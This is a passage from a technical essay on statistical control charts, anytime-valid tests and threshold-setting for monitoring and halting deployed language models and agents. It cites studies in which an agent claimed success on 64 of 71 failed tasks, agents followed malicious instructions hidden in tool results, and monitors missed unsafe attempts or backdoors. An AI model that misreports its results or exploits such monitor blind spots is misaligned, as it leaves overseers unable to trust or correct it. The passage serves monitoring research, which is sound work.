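so the upper control limit is 2% + 3 × 0.44, or about 3.3%. The operator needs no lower limit, because fewer harmful answers are not a reason to halt. In whole numbers, the chart raises an alarm on any day with 34 or more harmful answers.

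The binomial distribution gives the exact error rates. If nothing has changed, the chance of 34 or more is 0.243% a day, so the average run length (the average number of checks before an alarm) is 411 days. The normal distribution would give 741 days, which is too high because counts of rare events have a long tail on the high side. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography also describes this problem for charts of defects and failures.

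If the rate rises to 3%, the chance of an alarm is 25.3% a day. Detection then takes 4.0 days on average, counting the first day at the new rate as day one, and 13% of such shifts would still be undetected after a week.

These figures assume that the operator knows the normal rate exactly. With thirty days of reference data, the operator can estimate a 2% rate only to within about 0.16 percentage points. If the estimate were 1.9%, the limit would drop to 3.2%, and the average time between false alarms would fall from 411 days to 133.

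### CUSUM

A Shewhart chart judges each day separately. Four days in a row at 3% would not cross its limit, although together they are strong evidence of a change. Shewhart later recommended treating seven consecutive points on the same side of the average as a warning. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a more general solution, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which keeps a running total of deviations. Bourazas explains in university lecture slides that a CUSUM chart detects small, persistent shifts much faster, while a Shewhart chart is adequate for large, abrupt ones.

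One version of CUSUM compares two explanations of each day's results. If the system gives x harmful answers to 1,000 requests, the day's score is the logarithm of how much more probable that result is at a rate of 3% than at 2%:

score = x × ln(0.03 / 0.02) + (1,000 − x) × ln(0.97 / 0.98) ≈ 0.416x − 10.26

The running total is then

total today = the larger of 0 and (total yesterday + score today)

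A day with 25 or more harmful answers raises the total, and a day with 24 or fewer lowers it, though never below zero. An unchanged system lowers the total by 1.9 a day on average, and one that gives harmful answers 3% of the time raises it by 2.2. Suppose the alarm level is ln(1,000), or about 6.9, and the total starts at zero. Four days with 29, 31, 28 and 32 harmful answers would bring the total to 1.8, 4.4, 5.8 and 8.9. CUSUM would raise an alarm on the fourth day, but the Shewhart chart would not raise one on any of the four days.

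A betting argument shows that this level gives an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms. In it, a bettor stakes a new dollar every morning on the claim that the rate has risen to 3%. Each harmful answer multiplies every dollar already staked by 1.5 (0.03/0.02), and each safe answer multiplies it by about 0.99 (0.97/0.98). If the true rate is still 2%, the bets are fair, because 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1. When the CUSUM total reaches ln(1,000), at least one of those dollars has grown to $1,000. Fair bets cannot return more on average than the bettor puts in, which is one dollar a day, so the alarm must take at least 1,000 days on average. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that CUSUM belongs to a wider class of procedures, e-detectors, for which such a lower bound is easy to obtain.

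The bound is conservative, since a standard approximation puts the actual average at about 5,000 days. Dividing 6.9 by 2.2 gives a delay of roughly three days, and about half of all shifts to 3% would trigger an alarm by the third day. The average delay is slightly longer, at 3.9 days, because some shifts begin with a few low counts and the total usually overshoots the alarm level.

| Chart | Average days between false alarms | Average delay for a shift to 3% | Shifts undetected after a week |
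|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limit 3.3% | 411 | 4.0 days | 13% |
| CUSUM, alarm level 6.9 | at least 1,000, probably about 5,000 | 3.9 days | about 5% |
| CUSUM, alarm level 4.4 | about 400 | about 2.7 days | about 2% |

CUSUM can therefore match the Shewhart chart's delay with far fewer false alarms, or match its false-alarm rate and detect the shift more than a day sooner. But the operator has to choose the size of shift to look for. If the rate rose only to 2.5%, the Shewhart chart would take 21 days on average to detect it, and the CUSUM with the higher alarm level about 17. An operator who cares about a half-point rise should calculate the scores for 2.5% instead of 3%. The international standard *Control charts* sets out decision rules for CUSUM and ways to calculate their average run lengths.

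### What breaks the textbook figures

The calculation assumed new, independent requests. Many operators rerun the same battery every day, which makes the results vary less. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fixed questions always produce a harmful answer, 20 do so half the time, and the rest never do. The average rate is 2%, as before, but the standard deviation is only 0.22 points, and the correct upper limit is about 2.7%. If the 20 intermittent questions began producing harmful answers every time, the rate would be exactly 3% every day, and a Shewhart chart with the textbook limit of 3.3% would never raise an alarm. Operators who use a fixed battery should therefore estimate the standard deviation from the day-to-day results in the reference period, not from the binomial formula.

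Differences between servers, which Kaplan found could reach about 3 points, make false alarms more frequent. Even if they added daily variation with a standard deviation of only half a point, the average time between false alarms on the Shewhart chart would fall from 411 days to about six weeks. A reference period has to be long enough to include the servers that normally handle the requests.

Correlated answers also cause false alarms. If the 1,000 answers come from 100 conversations with ten answers each, and answers within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times what it would be if the answers were independent. The chart would then raise a false alarm about every four weeks. Giving each conversation a single score avoids this, although the operator then has only 100 scores a day.

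Correlation can also extend from one day to the next, for example when users respond to earlier answers. Xie suggests looking for changes in how the score depends on what came before, as well as in its overall distribution. *E-detectors* (2022) presents a form of CUSUM that keeps its guarantee on average run length without assuming that observations are independent and identically distributed. It also works when the operator can't specify an exact probability for each score, as with a judge's grades from 1 to 7. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as the first known methods with a proven guarantee for many problems of this kind.

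Monitoring more metrics produces more false alarms at every check, as in the earlier example of 20 dimensions. Twenty independent Shewhart charts like the one above would together raise a false alarm about every 21 days. With CUSUM, the operator can raise each metric's alarm level from ln(1,000) to ln(20,000), or about 9.9. The whole set then averages at least 1,000 days between false alarms, even if the metrics are correlated. In the example, the higher alarm level adds a little over a day to the detection delay.

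### Fixed probes and live traffic

An operator can also chart the answers to real users, which requires no extra requests and covers uses that no battery includes. But users' requests change too. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how much they change in WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They compared sets of prompts using MAUVE, a measure that is close to 1 when two sets have similar distributions and close to 0 when they differ greatly.

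Random samples from the whole collection had a similarity score of 0.96. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and the score fell as the gap between periods grew. Groups of users who differed in how early they joined or how often they wrote averaged 0.61, and users in different places averaged 0.05. In a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer and to set more detailed requirements. A chart of live traffic could therefore cross its limit even if the model hasn't changed.

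Their second finding needs more caution. They trained small models on one set of prompts and compared these mismatched models with models trained on prompts like those in the test. The abstract's "73% average loss" means that the mismatched model lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4o, not that its accuracy fell. For shifts over time, it lost 44% and won 37%, a fairly small gap. For user groups and places, it lost 88% and won only 1 to 2%.

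The size of a shift in prompts also poorly predicted the size of the loss. By MAUVE, user groups differed slightly less than time periods, yet losses were twice as frequent in the user-group comparison. This may be partly because the better-matched models in the time comparison had also trained on the older prompts, so the two models being compared had more in common. Crossing a MAUVE threshold would be hard to justify as a reason to halt, but it could show when a battery no longer resembles what users ask.

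Operators can limit the effect of changing requests by sorting live traffic into types and charting each type separately. They can also combine the rates, weighting each type by its share of requests in the reference period. In the earlier example of a system that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 1% of ordinary ones, the adjusted refusal rate would stay at about 2.0% even if the share of harmful requests doubled. Sorting by type doesn't help when new kinds of request appear or when requests within a type become harder. A fixed battery avoids those problems but doesn't measure behavior in uses outside it, so operators need both methods.

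### Tests that remain valid at every check

Even if nothing changes, a control chart will eventually raise a false alarm. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising one, however often the operator looks at the data. It uses the same kind of bet as CUSUM, but the bettor stakes one dollar at the start and adds no more.

The key result is Ville's inequality. If the bets are fair or unfavorable to the bettor, who starts with $1, then

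probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

For α = 5%, the alarm level is $20, because a bettor who starts with $1 and makes fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a bettor who stopped at $20 would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. The 5% limit applies to the entire run, so an operator can check after every answer and stop at any time.

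In the example with 1,000 requests a day, the test would take about two days to detect a system that had been at 3% from the start. If the system ran at 2% for 100 days before rising to 3%, the bettor would have lost nearly everything by then and would need about three more months to reach $20. CUSUM avoids this problem by staking a new dollar every day, but it guarantees only a long average time between false alarms. An anytime-valid test with a fixed bet is therefore suited to checking for a change from a known date, such as after an update, while CUSUM is suited to monitoring for changes that could come on any day.

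A bet can also allow for an uncertain baseline. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that should reach its intended position between 65% and 85% of the time. A bet multiplies the stake by 1.1 if the agent succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. At the highest permitted success rate, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bettor cannot expect to gain at any rate in the range.

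The same approach can allow for a tolerance, such as accepting any harmful-answer rate up to 2.5%. Multiplying the stake by 1.2 for each harmful answer and by about 0.995 for each safe one makes the bet fair at 2.5% and unfavorable at lower rates, so the false-alarm limit covers every acceptable rate. However, a system at 3% from the start would take about eight days to detect instead of two.

### A behavioral shift test with a tolerance

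Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied testing by betting to language models. Their test gives each prompt to both the old version and the new one. A scoring function rates each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, then turns each score into a bet, and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

[1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score)] / exp(ε)

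The network trains only on earlier prompts, so each bet is set before the result is known. The network learns which scores the old version produces more often than the new one. This lets the test detect changes that leave the average score the same, such as more replies scoring at both extremes.

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable distance between the two versions' score distributions, where distance means the largest average advantage that such a network could find. The test divides the bettor's wealth by exp(ε) after every prompt, so wealth can grow steadily only if the real difference exceeds ε. With an ε of 0.0038, these divisions reduce the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for any difference within the tolerance.

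Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero, so that any change counted. They removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B and two other small models by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints of each. Using up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes.

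To measure false alarms, they compared each unchanged model with itself 24 times, using up to 4,000 prompts each time. They also ran the conventional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 prompts. The table shows how many of the 24 runs ended in a false alarm.

| Model | Betting test | Conventional test, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 0 | 2 |

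Richter and colleagues take this as evidence that repetition inflates the conventional test's errors. That is true in theory, but the difference between one false alarm and four, in 72 runs each, could easily be chance. The betting test's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust it.

They then tried several tolerances on five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned for unrelated tasks, such as writing code or classifying text. All five had become more toxic. The tolerances ranged from 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, to 0.076, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and a version that someone had trained to refuse less. At the lowest tolerance, the test detected all five versions in every run. Detection became rarer as the tolerance approached a version's estimated distance from the original.

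Both tolerances have a clear meaning, but neither shows how much additional toxicity is acceptable. The estimates also depend on the amount of data. For two of the altered checkpoints, the estimated distance kept growing until the network had trained on the whole dataset. A tolerance estimated from a small sample may therefore fall below the true distance, and a harmless variation could then trigger the alarm.

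In the translation experiments, the same rule produced very different tolerances. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the change in translation scores that resulted from adding examples to the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the tolerance was 0.0072. The test distinguished that model from Aya-23-8B, which was trained to follow instructions in many languages, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the tolerance was 0.0604, more than eight times as large, and the test found no difference from a larger Aya model in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Aya-23-8B's translations were much better than Llama 3 8B's, so the alarm in that comparison signaled an improvement. An operator would have to check which way the scores moved before acting on an alarm.

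The test cannot be expected to find backdoors, which change behavior only in response to a rare trigger. It also needs a scoring function, and Richter and colleagues acknowledge that measuring traits such as deception remains an open problem. They suggest monitoring several behaviors with separate tolerances by running one test for each and dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests.

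### Fixed and moving baselines

The baseline so far has been fixed, which is a problem for agents that are supposed to learn. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five GPT-4o-mini agents that asked each other questions and stored what they learned in memory. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10, such as those about the weather, had answers that changed over time. The chart tracked one number that summarized how the group as a whole answered.

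Helm and colleagues first set fixed control limits using data from steps 100 to 300. As the agents went on learning, the monitored number drifted below the lower limit and triggered repeated false alarms. When the researchers instead recalculated the limits at every step from the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly inside them. Preventing the agents from updating their answers would have kept the chart stable but made the agents worse. In a run where the agents kept their old answers, the group settled into a fixed pattern and its accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%.

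After a lasting change, the window of a moving baseline gradually fills with new data, and the chart then treats the new behavior as normal, so an operator who misses the first alarms may get no more. Helm and colleagues point out that this also applies to CUSUM if its reference comes from recent data. More generally, a moving baseline can absorb a gradual harmful change. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect all harmful drift. Their proofs about moving baselines assume independent measurements, but they acknowledge that measurements are not independent in their simulation or in real systems.

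An operator can reduce the problem by keeping two charts. One uses a moving baseline, and the other uses an anchored baseline, which is a fixed version or period that the operator has examined and approved.

| Anchored chart | Moving chart | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Alarm | A recent change that is still close to the approved behavior | Recent releases, servers and changes in requests |
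| Alarm | No alarm | Behavior that moved away from the approved baseline some time ago or gradually | Whether the total change is acceptable |
| Alarm | Alarm | A recent change that is also large compared with the approved baseline | The affected behavior, immediately |

The two charts can cover different questions. A model should treat harmful requests the same way next year as it does today, so learning does not justify a change that triggers an alarm on the anchored chart. Answers to questions about current prices or a user's preferences should change, so a moving baseline suits these questions better. The operator can also score whether those answers are correct on the day, which often removes the need for a moving baseline.

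An anchored baseline will sometimes need replacing, for example after an update that the operator has tested and accepted. If the software replaces it automatically after every alarm, as Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor does, it becomes a moving baseline in practice. A person should decide whether to replace it and record the reason. That person should also compare the proposed baseline with the original, since several acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. This is another reason to store the original replies.

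## Four ways to justify a threshold

The charts and tests described so far show how often a given threshold would raise an alarm, but not why an operator should halt a system at that threshold rather than another. An operator can justify a threshold by how rarely an unchanged system reaches it, how much harm is tolerable, the consequences of wrong decisions, or how known failures scored, but each justification requires at least one number that cannot be measured.

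### A budget for false alarms

An operator can measure how much an unchanged system's readings vary. False alarms take up staff time, and people who get too many stop responding, so the operator can tolerate only a limited number, perhaps one a year. A reading that an unchanged system would produce less often than that suggests that something has changed. On this argument, the operator should halt the system at that level.

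The last step doesn't follow, because a change can be real and harmless. The threshold also depends on how much data the operator collects. If a system normally answers 2% of harmful requests, the three-sigma limit is 6.2% for a daily sample of 100 requests, 3.3% for 1,000 and 2.04% for a million. A rise to 3% does the same damage in all three cases but exceeds only the last limit.

Someone who favors a false-alarm budget can answer with a weaker claim, that a rare reading justifies an investigation and the budget keeps the number of needless investigations manageable. This argument is also the easiest of the four to apply, since it requires neither examples of failure nor an estimate of harm.

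Shewhart justified three sigma on economic grounds, using the balance described earlier between needless searches and missed trouble. Wheeler, in *Why Three-Sigma Limits?*, quotes him as placing the limits where "looking for an assignable cause is worthwhile". In 1935, the British Standards Institution replaced three sigma with limits based on probability, which an unchanged process would cross once in 1,000 readings on each side. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, Shewhart kept to three sigma partly because its calculation did not depend on the shape of the distribution. The economic balance may be very different for a language model, so three sigma is a reasonable first threshold for starting an investigation but does not justify a halt.

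The 12-standard-deviation threshold in Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability monitor is harder to defend. If the readings followed a normal distribution, an unchanged endpoint would essentially never exceed it. If the distribution's shape is unknown, the chance could be as high as 1 in 145 per check, or about 60 false alarms a year per endpoint with hourly checks. The threshold therefore does not correspond to any particular false-alarm rate. To justify it by a false-alarm budget, someone would have to run the monitor on models known to be unchanged and count the alarms.

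### Tolerable harm

An operator can instead start from the number of people the system could harm. The operator decides how many additional harmful conversations a day are acceptable and converts that number into a rate:

tolerance = acceptable additional harmful conversations per day / conversations per day

If the harmful rate rises by more than the tolerance, the system is doing more harm than the operator has agreed to accept, so the operator should halt it.

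Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 0.02% of them harmful, and the operator would accept at most 1,000 more harmful ones. The tolerance is 0.01 percentage points, so the limit is 0.03%, or 3,000 harmful conversations a day instead of 2,000. The number of independent conversations needed from each version to detect this rise, at 80% power and the 5% level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.0002 × 0.9998 + 0.0003 × 0.9997] / 0.0001² ≈ 390,000

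With only 10,000 conversations from each version, the smallest rise the operator could reliably detect would be to about 0.13%, or nearly 11,000 more harmful conversations a day.

One option for an operator whose tolerance is smaller than the test can detect is to score more live traffic. The 390,000 conversations required are only 4% of a day's total, but an AI judge has to be extremely accurate to be useful when harmful conversations are this rare. If the judge catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the operator needs about 25 million conversations per version. An increase of 0.008 points in the judge's false positive rate would then look the same as the real change.

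Another option is to concentrate on risky requests. If nearly all the harm occurs in 1% of conversations, such as those about weapons or self-harm, the harmful rate among them rises from 2% to 3%. About 3,800 such conversations per version are enough to detect that rise, but this approach misses new harm in other conversations.

The operator can also limit exposure by giving the new version to only 1% of users. The new version then handles 100,000 conversations a day, so collecting 390,000 takes about four days. If the harmful rate has risen to 0.03%, users will have had about 39 more harmful conversations by then. If everyone had received the update and the operator could still score only 100,000 conversations a day, the number would be about 3,900.

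If none of these options is practical, the operator should record the larger change the test can detect and rely on other safeguards for smaller ones. These could include a filter on the model's answers, or a rule that one confirmed case of the worst kind triggers a halt.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) builds a tolerance into a statistical test for classifiers that keep adapting after deployment. The test raises an alarm when the lower confidence bound on the current error rate exceeds the upper bound on the original rate by more than the tolerance. This limits the chance of ever raising an alarm while the true increase is within the tolerance, but the operator has to supply the tolerance.

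The test also averages errors over the whole period since deployment. If the error rate stays at its original level for 100 days and then rises by twice the tolerance, the average won't exceed the limit for another 100 days. An operator who wants a faster response has to define the tolerance over a fixed period, such as a day or a week.

The main weakness of this argument is that the data don't show why the limit should be 1,000 conversations rather than 100 or 10,000. A fixed number also favors small services. A service with 10,000 conversations a day would add 1,000 harmful ones only if its rate of harmful conversations rose by 10 percentage points.

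Every threshold implies some tolerance for harm, whether or not anyone has calculated it. An operator who relies on 10,000 conversations per version in effect accepts the risk of up to 11,000 more harmful conversations a day. Stating the number at least lets other people dispute it. To account for differences in deployment size, an operator can limit both the rate and the total number of harmful conversations and apply whichever limit is stricter.

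### The costs of wrong decisions

A decision about halting can go wrong in two ways. The operator can halt a system that has not become harmful, or keep running one that has. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a harmful shift has occurred, and measure the cost of each mistake relative to the right decision. Halting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false halt), and continuing has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Halting is cheaper when

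p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false halt)

which can be rearranged as

p > C(false halt) / (C(false halt) + C(miss))

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false halt, the operator should halt whenever the probability of a harmful shift exceeds 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Finding p takes a prior, which is the probability of a harmful shift before the test, and a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the shift has occurred than if it hasn't. Suppose that an operator tests every update with 1,000 new harmful requests. An unchanged system answers 2% of them, a harmful shift raises this to 3%, and past experience suggests that 1 update in 50 brings such a shift. The latest version gives 32 harmful answers. That result is 21 times as probable at 3% as at 2%, so

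odds of a harmful shift = (0.02 / 0.98) × 21 ≈ 0.43

which corresponds to a probability of 0.43 / 1.43, or 30%. The operator should halt if a miss costs nine times as much as a false halt, but not if the costs are equal. A three-sigma chart would not raise an alarm in either case, because its limit is 34.

The table shows how many harmful answers in 1,000 would justify a halt under other assumptions.

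| Prior probability of a harmful shift | Miss costs the same as a false halt | Miss costs 9 times as much | Miss costs 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42 | 37 | 31 |
| 2% | 35 | 29 | 23 |
| 10% | 30 | 25 | 19 |

With equal costs and a prior of 2%, the level is 35, which is very close to the three-sigma limit, so three sigma would suit that operator well, but only by coincidence. In the bottom right cell, the level is below the 20 harmful answers that an unchanged system gives on average, because the prior of 10% is far above the halting threshold of 1%. The operator would need an unusually good result to justify keeping the update.

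The operator can also investigate before deciding. In the example, suppose a false halt costs $20,000 and a miss costs $180,000. At a probability of 30%, the expected cost is $14,000 for halting and $54,000 for continuing. An investigation that settles the question for less than $14,000, including any harm done in the meantime, is better than doing either immediately.

In 1956, Duncan applied this kind of reasoning to the design of control charts. He chose the sample size, the time between samples and the control limits together to roughly maximize the average net income from a process. He assumed that production continues while engineers look for the cause of an out-of-limits result, so his limits show when to investigate, not when to halt.

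The same approach can help choose between the two CUSUM alarm levels compared earlier. The lower level gives a false alarm about every 400 days instead of every 5,000, but detects a shift to 3% about 1.2 days sooner. If each false alarm costs $20,000, the lower level costs about $17,000 a year more in false alarms. With one harmful shift a year, the lower level is worth choosing if a day of undetected harm costs more than about $14,000.

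All of this depends on figures that operators seldom know well. One harmful shift in 50 updates is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 11%, a range that covers every row of the table. The cost of a miss may include injuries or deaths, which many people would refuse to price. Costs are easier to measure in manufacturing, but even there, *Realistic economic design of Shewhart control charts* reports that some models based on Duncan's later assumptions substantially underestimate the average cost.

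The calculation is still useful, though these objections weaken any claim that it finds the one correct threshold. The formula needs only the relative harm of a miss and a needless halt, which an operator can estimate by asking how many needless halts would be worth accepting to prevent one miss. The uncertainty doesn't matter if the decision is the same across all plausible ratios and priors. Otherwise, the table shows which assumption the operator most needs to improve.

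### Calibration on known failures

An operator who has records of good and bad runs can use them to set the threshold. The operator picks a level that many bad runs reached but few good ones did, then checks it on runs that weren't used to set it. If future runs resemble the recorded ones, the alarm should perform about as well on them as it did in this check. The studies below test this method on single runs of AI agents rather than on new versions of a model, but it would work for versions too.

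*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a verifier, a model that scores every step of an agent's work. The method uses labeled runs to learn how many times more probable a sequence of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one. It records the highest value of this ratio in each successful run and sets the threshold near the top of those values. Using the highest value accounts for checking each run repeatedly.

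The more obvious approach is to stop a run when the verifier gives it a low chance of success. Sadhuka and colleagues show that this can stop many runs that would have succeeded, even if the verifier's probabilities are correct. Suppose the verifier gives 19,800 runs a 0.5% chance and 200 runs a 50% chance, and that 99 runs in the first group and 100 in the second would succeed. Stopping every run with a chance below 1% would stop 99 of the 199 successful runs, even though less than 1% of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

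On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed their method a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. It stopped 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failing ones. Applying the same 40% limit to the raw verifier score stopped 84% of the failing runs but also 60% of the successful ones. Even the better result would be unacceptable for most halts. The false-alarm guarantee holds only for runs like those used for calibration, and these experiments drew calibration and test runs from the same datasets.

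In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks. The agent failed 71 of them and claimed success in 64 of those failures, so its own reports were of little use. The monitor combines signs of trouble, such as unusual screen changes, heavy token use and phrases like "going in circles", into a cumulative sum (CUSUM). Kumar and colleagues set the alarm level using only successful runs, so they needed no labeled failures.

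With a 10% limit on false alarms, the alarm went off in 6.6% of successful runs and 42.3% of failures (95% interval about 31 to 55%), typically 31 steps before the end. Repeatedly setting the threshold on some successful runs and testing it on others gave figures of 5.6% and 41%. An alarm based only on the number of steps caught 34% of failures at a similar false-alarm rate, so much of the signal comes from failing runs taking longer.

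When a stronger model did the agent's planning, the false-alarm rate at the same alarm level tripled. The monitor also missed failures that were quick and looked normal. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, 22% on browser tasks and none on document or media-player tasks. The statistical guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures.

Kumar and colleagues also compared stopping a flagged run with calling in a stronger model. At a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate, stopping every flagged run would have cut the share of tasks fully completed from 80.3% to 72.3%. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks and let a stronger model step in after an alarm, 23 succeeded, though some might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. A threshold may therefore be reliable enough for calling in help but not for halting a run.

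In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) warns more strongly about new conditions. Gao used internal readings from a Qwen agent to predict whether it would follow malicious instructions hidden in its tool results. Each test case was ten attempts at the same task. One monitor had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

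Another of Gao's monitors had a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10%, but it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had been alike, a rate this high would have occurred only about once in 570 times. A third monitor, which also used the visible conversation, had a false alarm rate of 20.0%.

The number of good runs also limits what calibration can justify. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent good runs, because the chance that all 59 fall below the required level is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A 10% limit requires 29. In another of Gao's tests, only 23 good runs were available for calibration, so the procedure set no threshold, and the absence of alarms was not evidence that the monitor worked.

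| Monitor and test | Intended limit on false alarms | False alarms in the test | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-valuator, HotpotQA | 40% | 31% | 78% |
| CURA, held-out runs | 10% | 5.6% | 41% |
| Gao, second monitor, new tasks | 10% | 18.7% | 53% (20 of 38) |
| Gao, second monitor, new tasks | 5% | 0% | 5% (2 of 38) |

Future failures may be unlike any in the records, and calibrating on old failures cannot rule this out. An operator can reduce the problem by holding out whole groups of runs, such as all runs from one task type or one model version, instead of a random selection. This tests the threshold under conditions that were not used to set it. A new model version needs a new calibration. Setting the threshold on good runs alone helps with false alarms, but the operator cannot know what share of failures it catches without examples of failures.

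The operator also has to choose which error to limit. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), De Negri, Sartori and colleagues point out that a missed failure can do more damage than a false alarm when the content is harmful, so an operator might fix the share of misses rather than the share of false alarms. Their own experiments concern models that get stuck repeating themselves. Internal monitors at almost every layer of one model separated bad responses from good ones with an AUC above 0.96. But the monitor at the best layer flagged seven times as large a share of the text just before the repetition as the monitor at the worst layer. An operator who needs time to act should therefore calibrate on when the alarm goes off as well as whether it does.

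### Alarms on failures and alarms on scores

A threshold is easier to justify when the monitor counts failures directly. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) study a question-answering service that returns a set of possible answers, where a miss is a set without the correct answer. They use labeled questions to calculate an upper bound on the normal miss rate, and call this bound the allowance. The monitor then bets, as described for anytime-valid tests, that the miss rate exceeds the allowance.

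They compared this alarm with one that looks for any change in the distribution of the model's scores. In simulations, they changed the scores in three ways that left every miss the same. The alarm on misses went off in 0.3% of runs for each change, while the alarm on scores went off in 14.2%, 96.4% and 96.9%. The alarm on scores was working as designed, but halting the model would not have protected anyone, because the misses had not changed.

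Dubey and Huo also replayed a small Qwen model's scores on MMLU-Pro with shifts from one subject to another. The alarm on misses went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift. These results come from only one small model and one test. The alarm is also much less reliable at detecting small rises above the allowance. In simulations with an allowance of 10%, it detected a rise to 12.3% in only 60% of runs, and a rise to 14.6% or more in about 99%.

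The allowance can be loose. In one experiment with a target miss rate of 10% and 100 labeled questions, the allowance was 17.5%, so the monitor would have treated a rise to 17% as acceptable. More labeled questions would tighten the allowance. The method also needs the correct answer to every question it bets on. For harmful conversations, people or a judge would have to supply the labels, and using a judge would bring back its errors.

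In the same study, Dubey and Huo replaced the model with a smaller one. When they kept the threshold set on the old model's scores, the miss rate rose to 15.4%. With a threshold set on data from the new model, it was 8.9%, below the 10% target. Updating a model without recalibrating its thresholds may therefore cause the harm the thresholds are meant to prevent.

### Combining the four

The arguments fit together because each covers something that the others leave out. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) belongs to a line of work that already combines two of them, by choosing the cheapest chart that also meets limits on its error rates. An operator can extend this approach to all four:

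1. Choose a quantity that counts failures as directly as the budget for labels allows.
2. Set a tolerance from exposure, with a time limit.
3. Work out the smallest change that the test can detect. If it is larger than the tolerance, collect more data, concentrate on risky requests or limit exposure.
4. Use the costs and the prior to find the level at which to act, and raise it if it would exceed the false-alarm budget.
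5. Check the level on good and bad versions that played no part in setting it, including some from different conditions.
6. Write down every number and its source before the first reading, as clinical trials do with their stopping boundaries.

In the example with 1,000 harmful requests, a prior of 2% and a miss nine times as bad as a false halt, the cost rule gives a level of 29 harmful answers. An unchanged system would reach 29 in about 3% of tests, which is too often for a halt but acceptable for an investigation, such as a second test with 4,000 new requests. If the first test gave 29, the cost rule would justify a halt at 99 or more harmful answers in the second. If the operator also wants no more than 1% of second tests on an unchanged system to cause a halt, the level rises to 102.

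This two-stage rule performs much better than the single three-sigma limit of 34. If the operator ran it every day, an unchanged system would trigger an investigation about once a month and a halt about once in nine years. After a shift to 3%, the rule would trigger a halt in 1.7 days on average, while the three-sigma chart would take 4.0 days to raise an alarm. These figures assume independent requests, a baseline of exactly 2% and a judge that makes no mistakes.

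The operator can test the rule on copies of the model with known faults, such as copies trained on measured amounts of harmful data, as in Kaplan's study. Even if the rule catches 20 out of 20 copies, its true detection rate for similar faults could be as low as 83%.

| Number to record | In the example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 2% | Evidence from the approved version |
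| Rise that must not go undetected | 1 point, or 1,000 more harmful answers per 100,000 harmful requests | Value judgment, informed by exposure |
| Prior probability of a harmful shift | 2% | Weak evidence from past updates |
| Cost of a miss relative to a false halt | 9 to 1 | Value judgment, partly informed by accounts |
| Limit on false halts in the second test | 1% | Value judgment |
| Levels for investigating and halting | 29 in 1,000, then 102 in 4,000 | Calculation from the numbers above |
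| Share of known bad versions caught | To be measured | Evidence, for faults like those tested |

When people disagree about a halt, this record shows whether they disagree about the evidence or about values. More testing can help settle the baseline or the prior, but not how many false halts are worth accepting to prevent one miss. The person responsible for the tripwire has to decide that, and should review the decision when the number of users or the possible harm changes.

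## Halting rules in practice

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have withdrawn updates, paused training and cut off internet access because of how their models behaved. Their published accounts include no case in which a measured behavior crossed a numerical threshold that the company had announced in advance. Usually, people noticed a problem and then had to decide how serious it was.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

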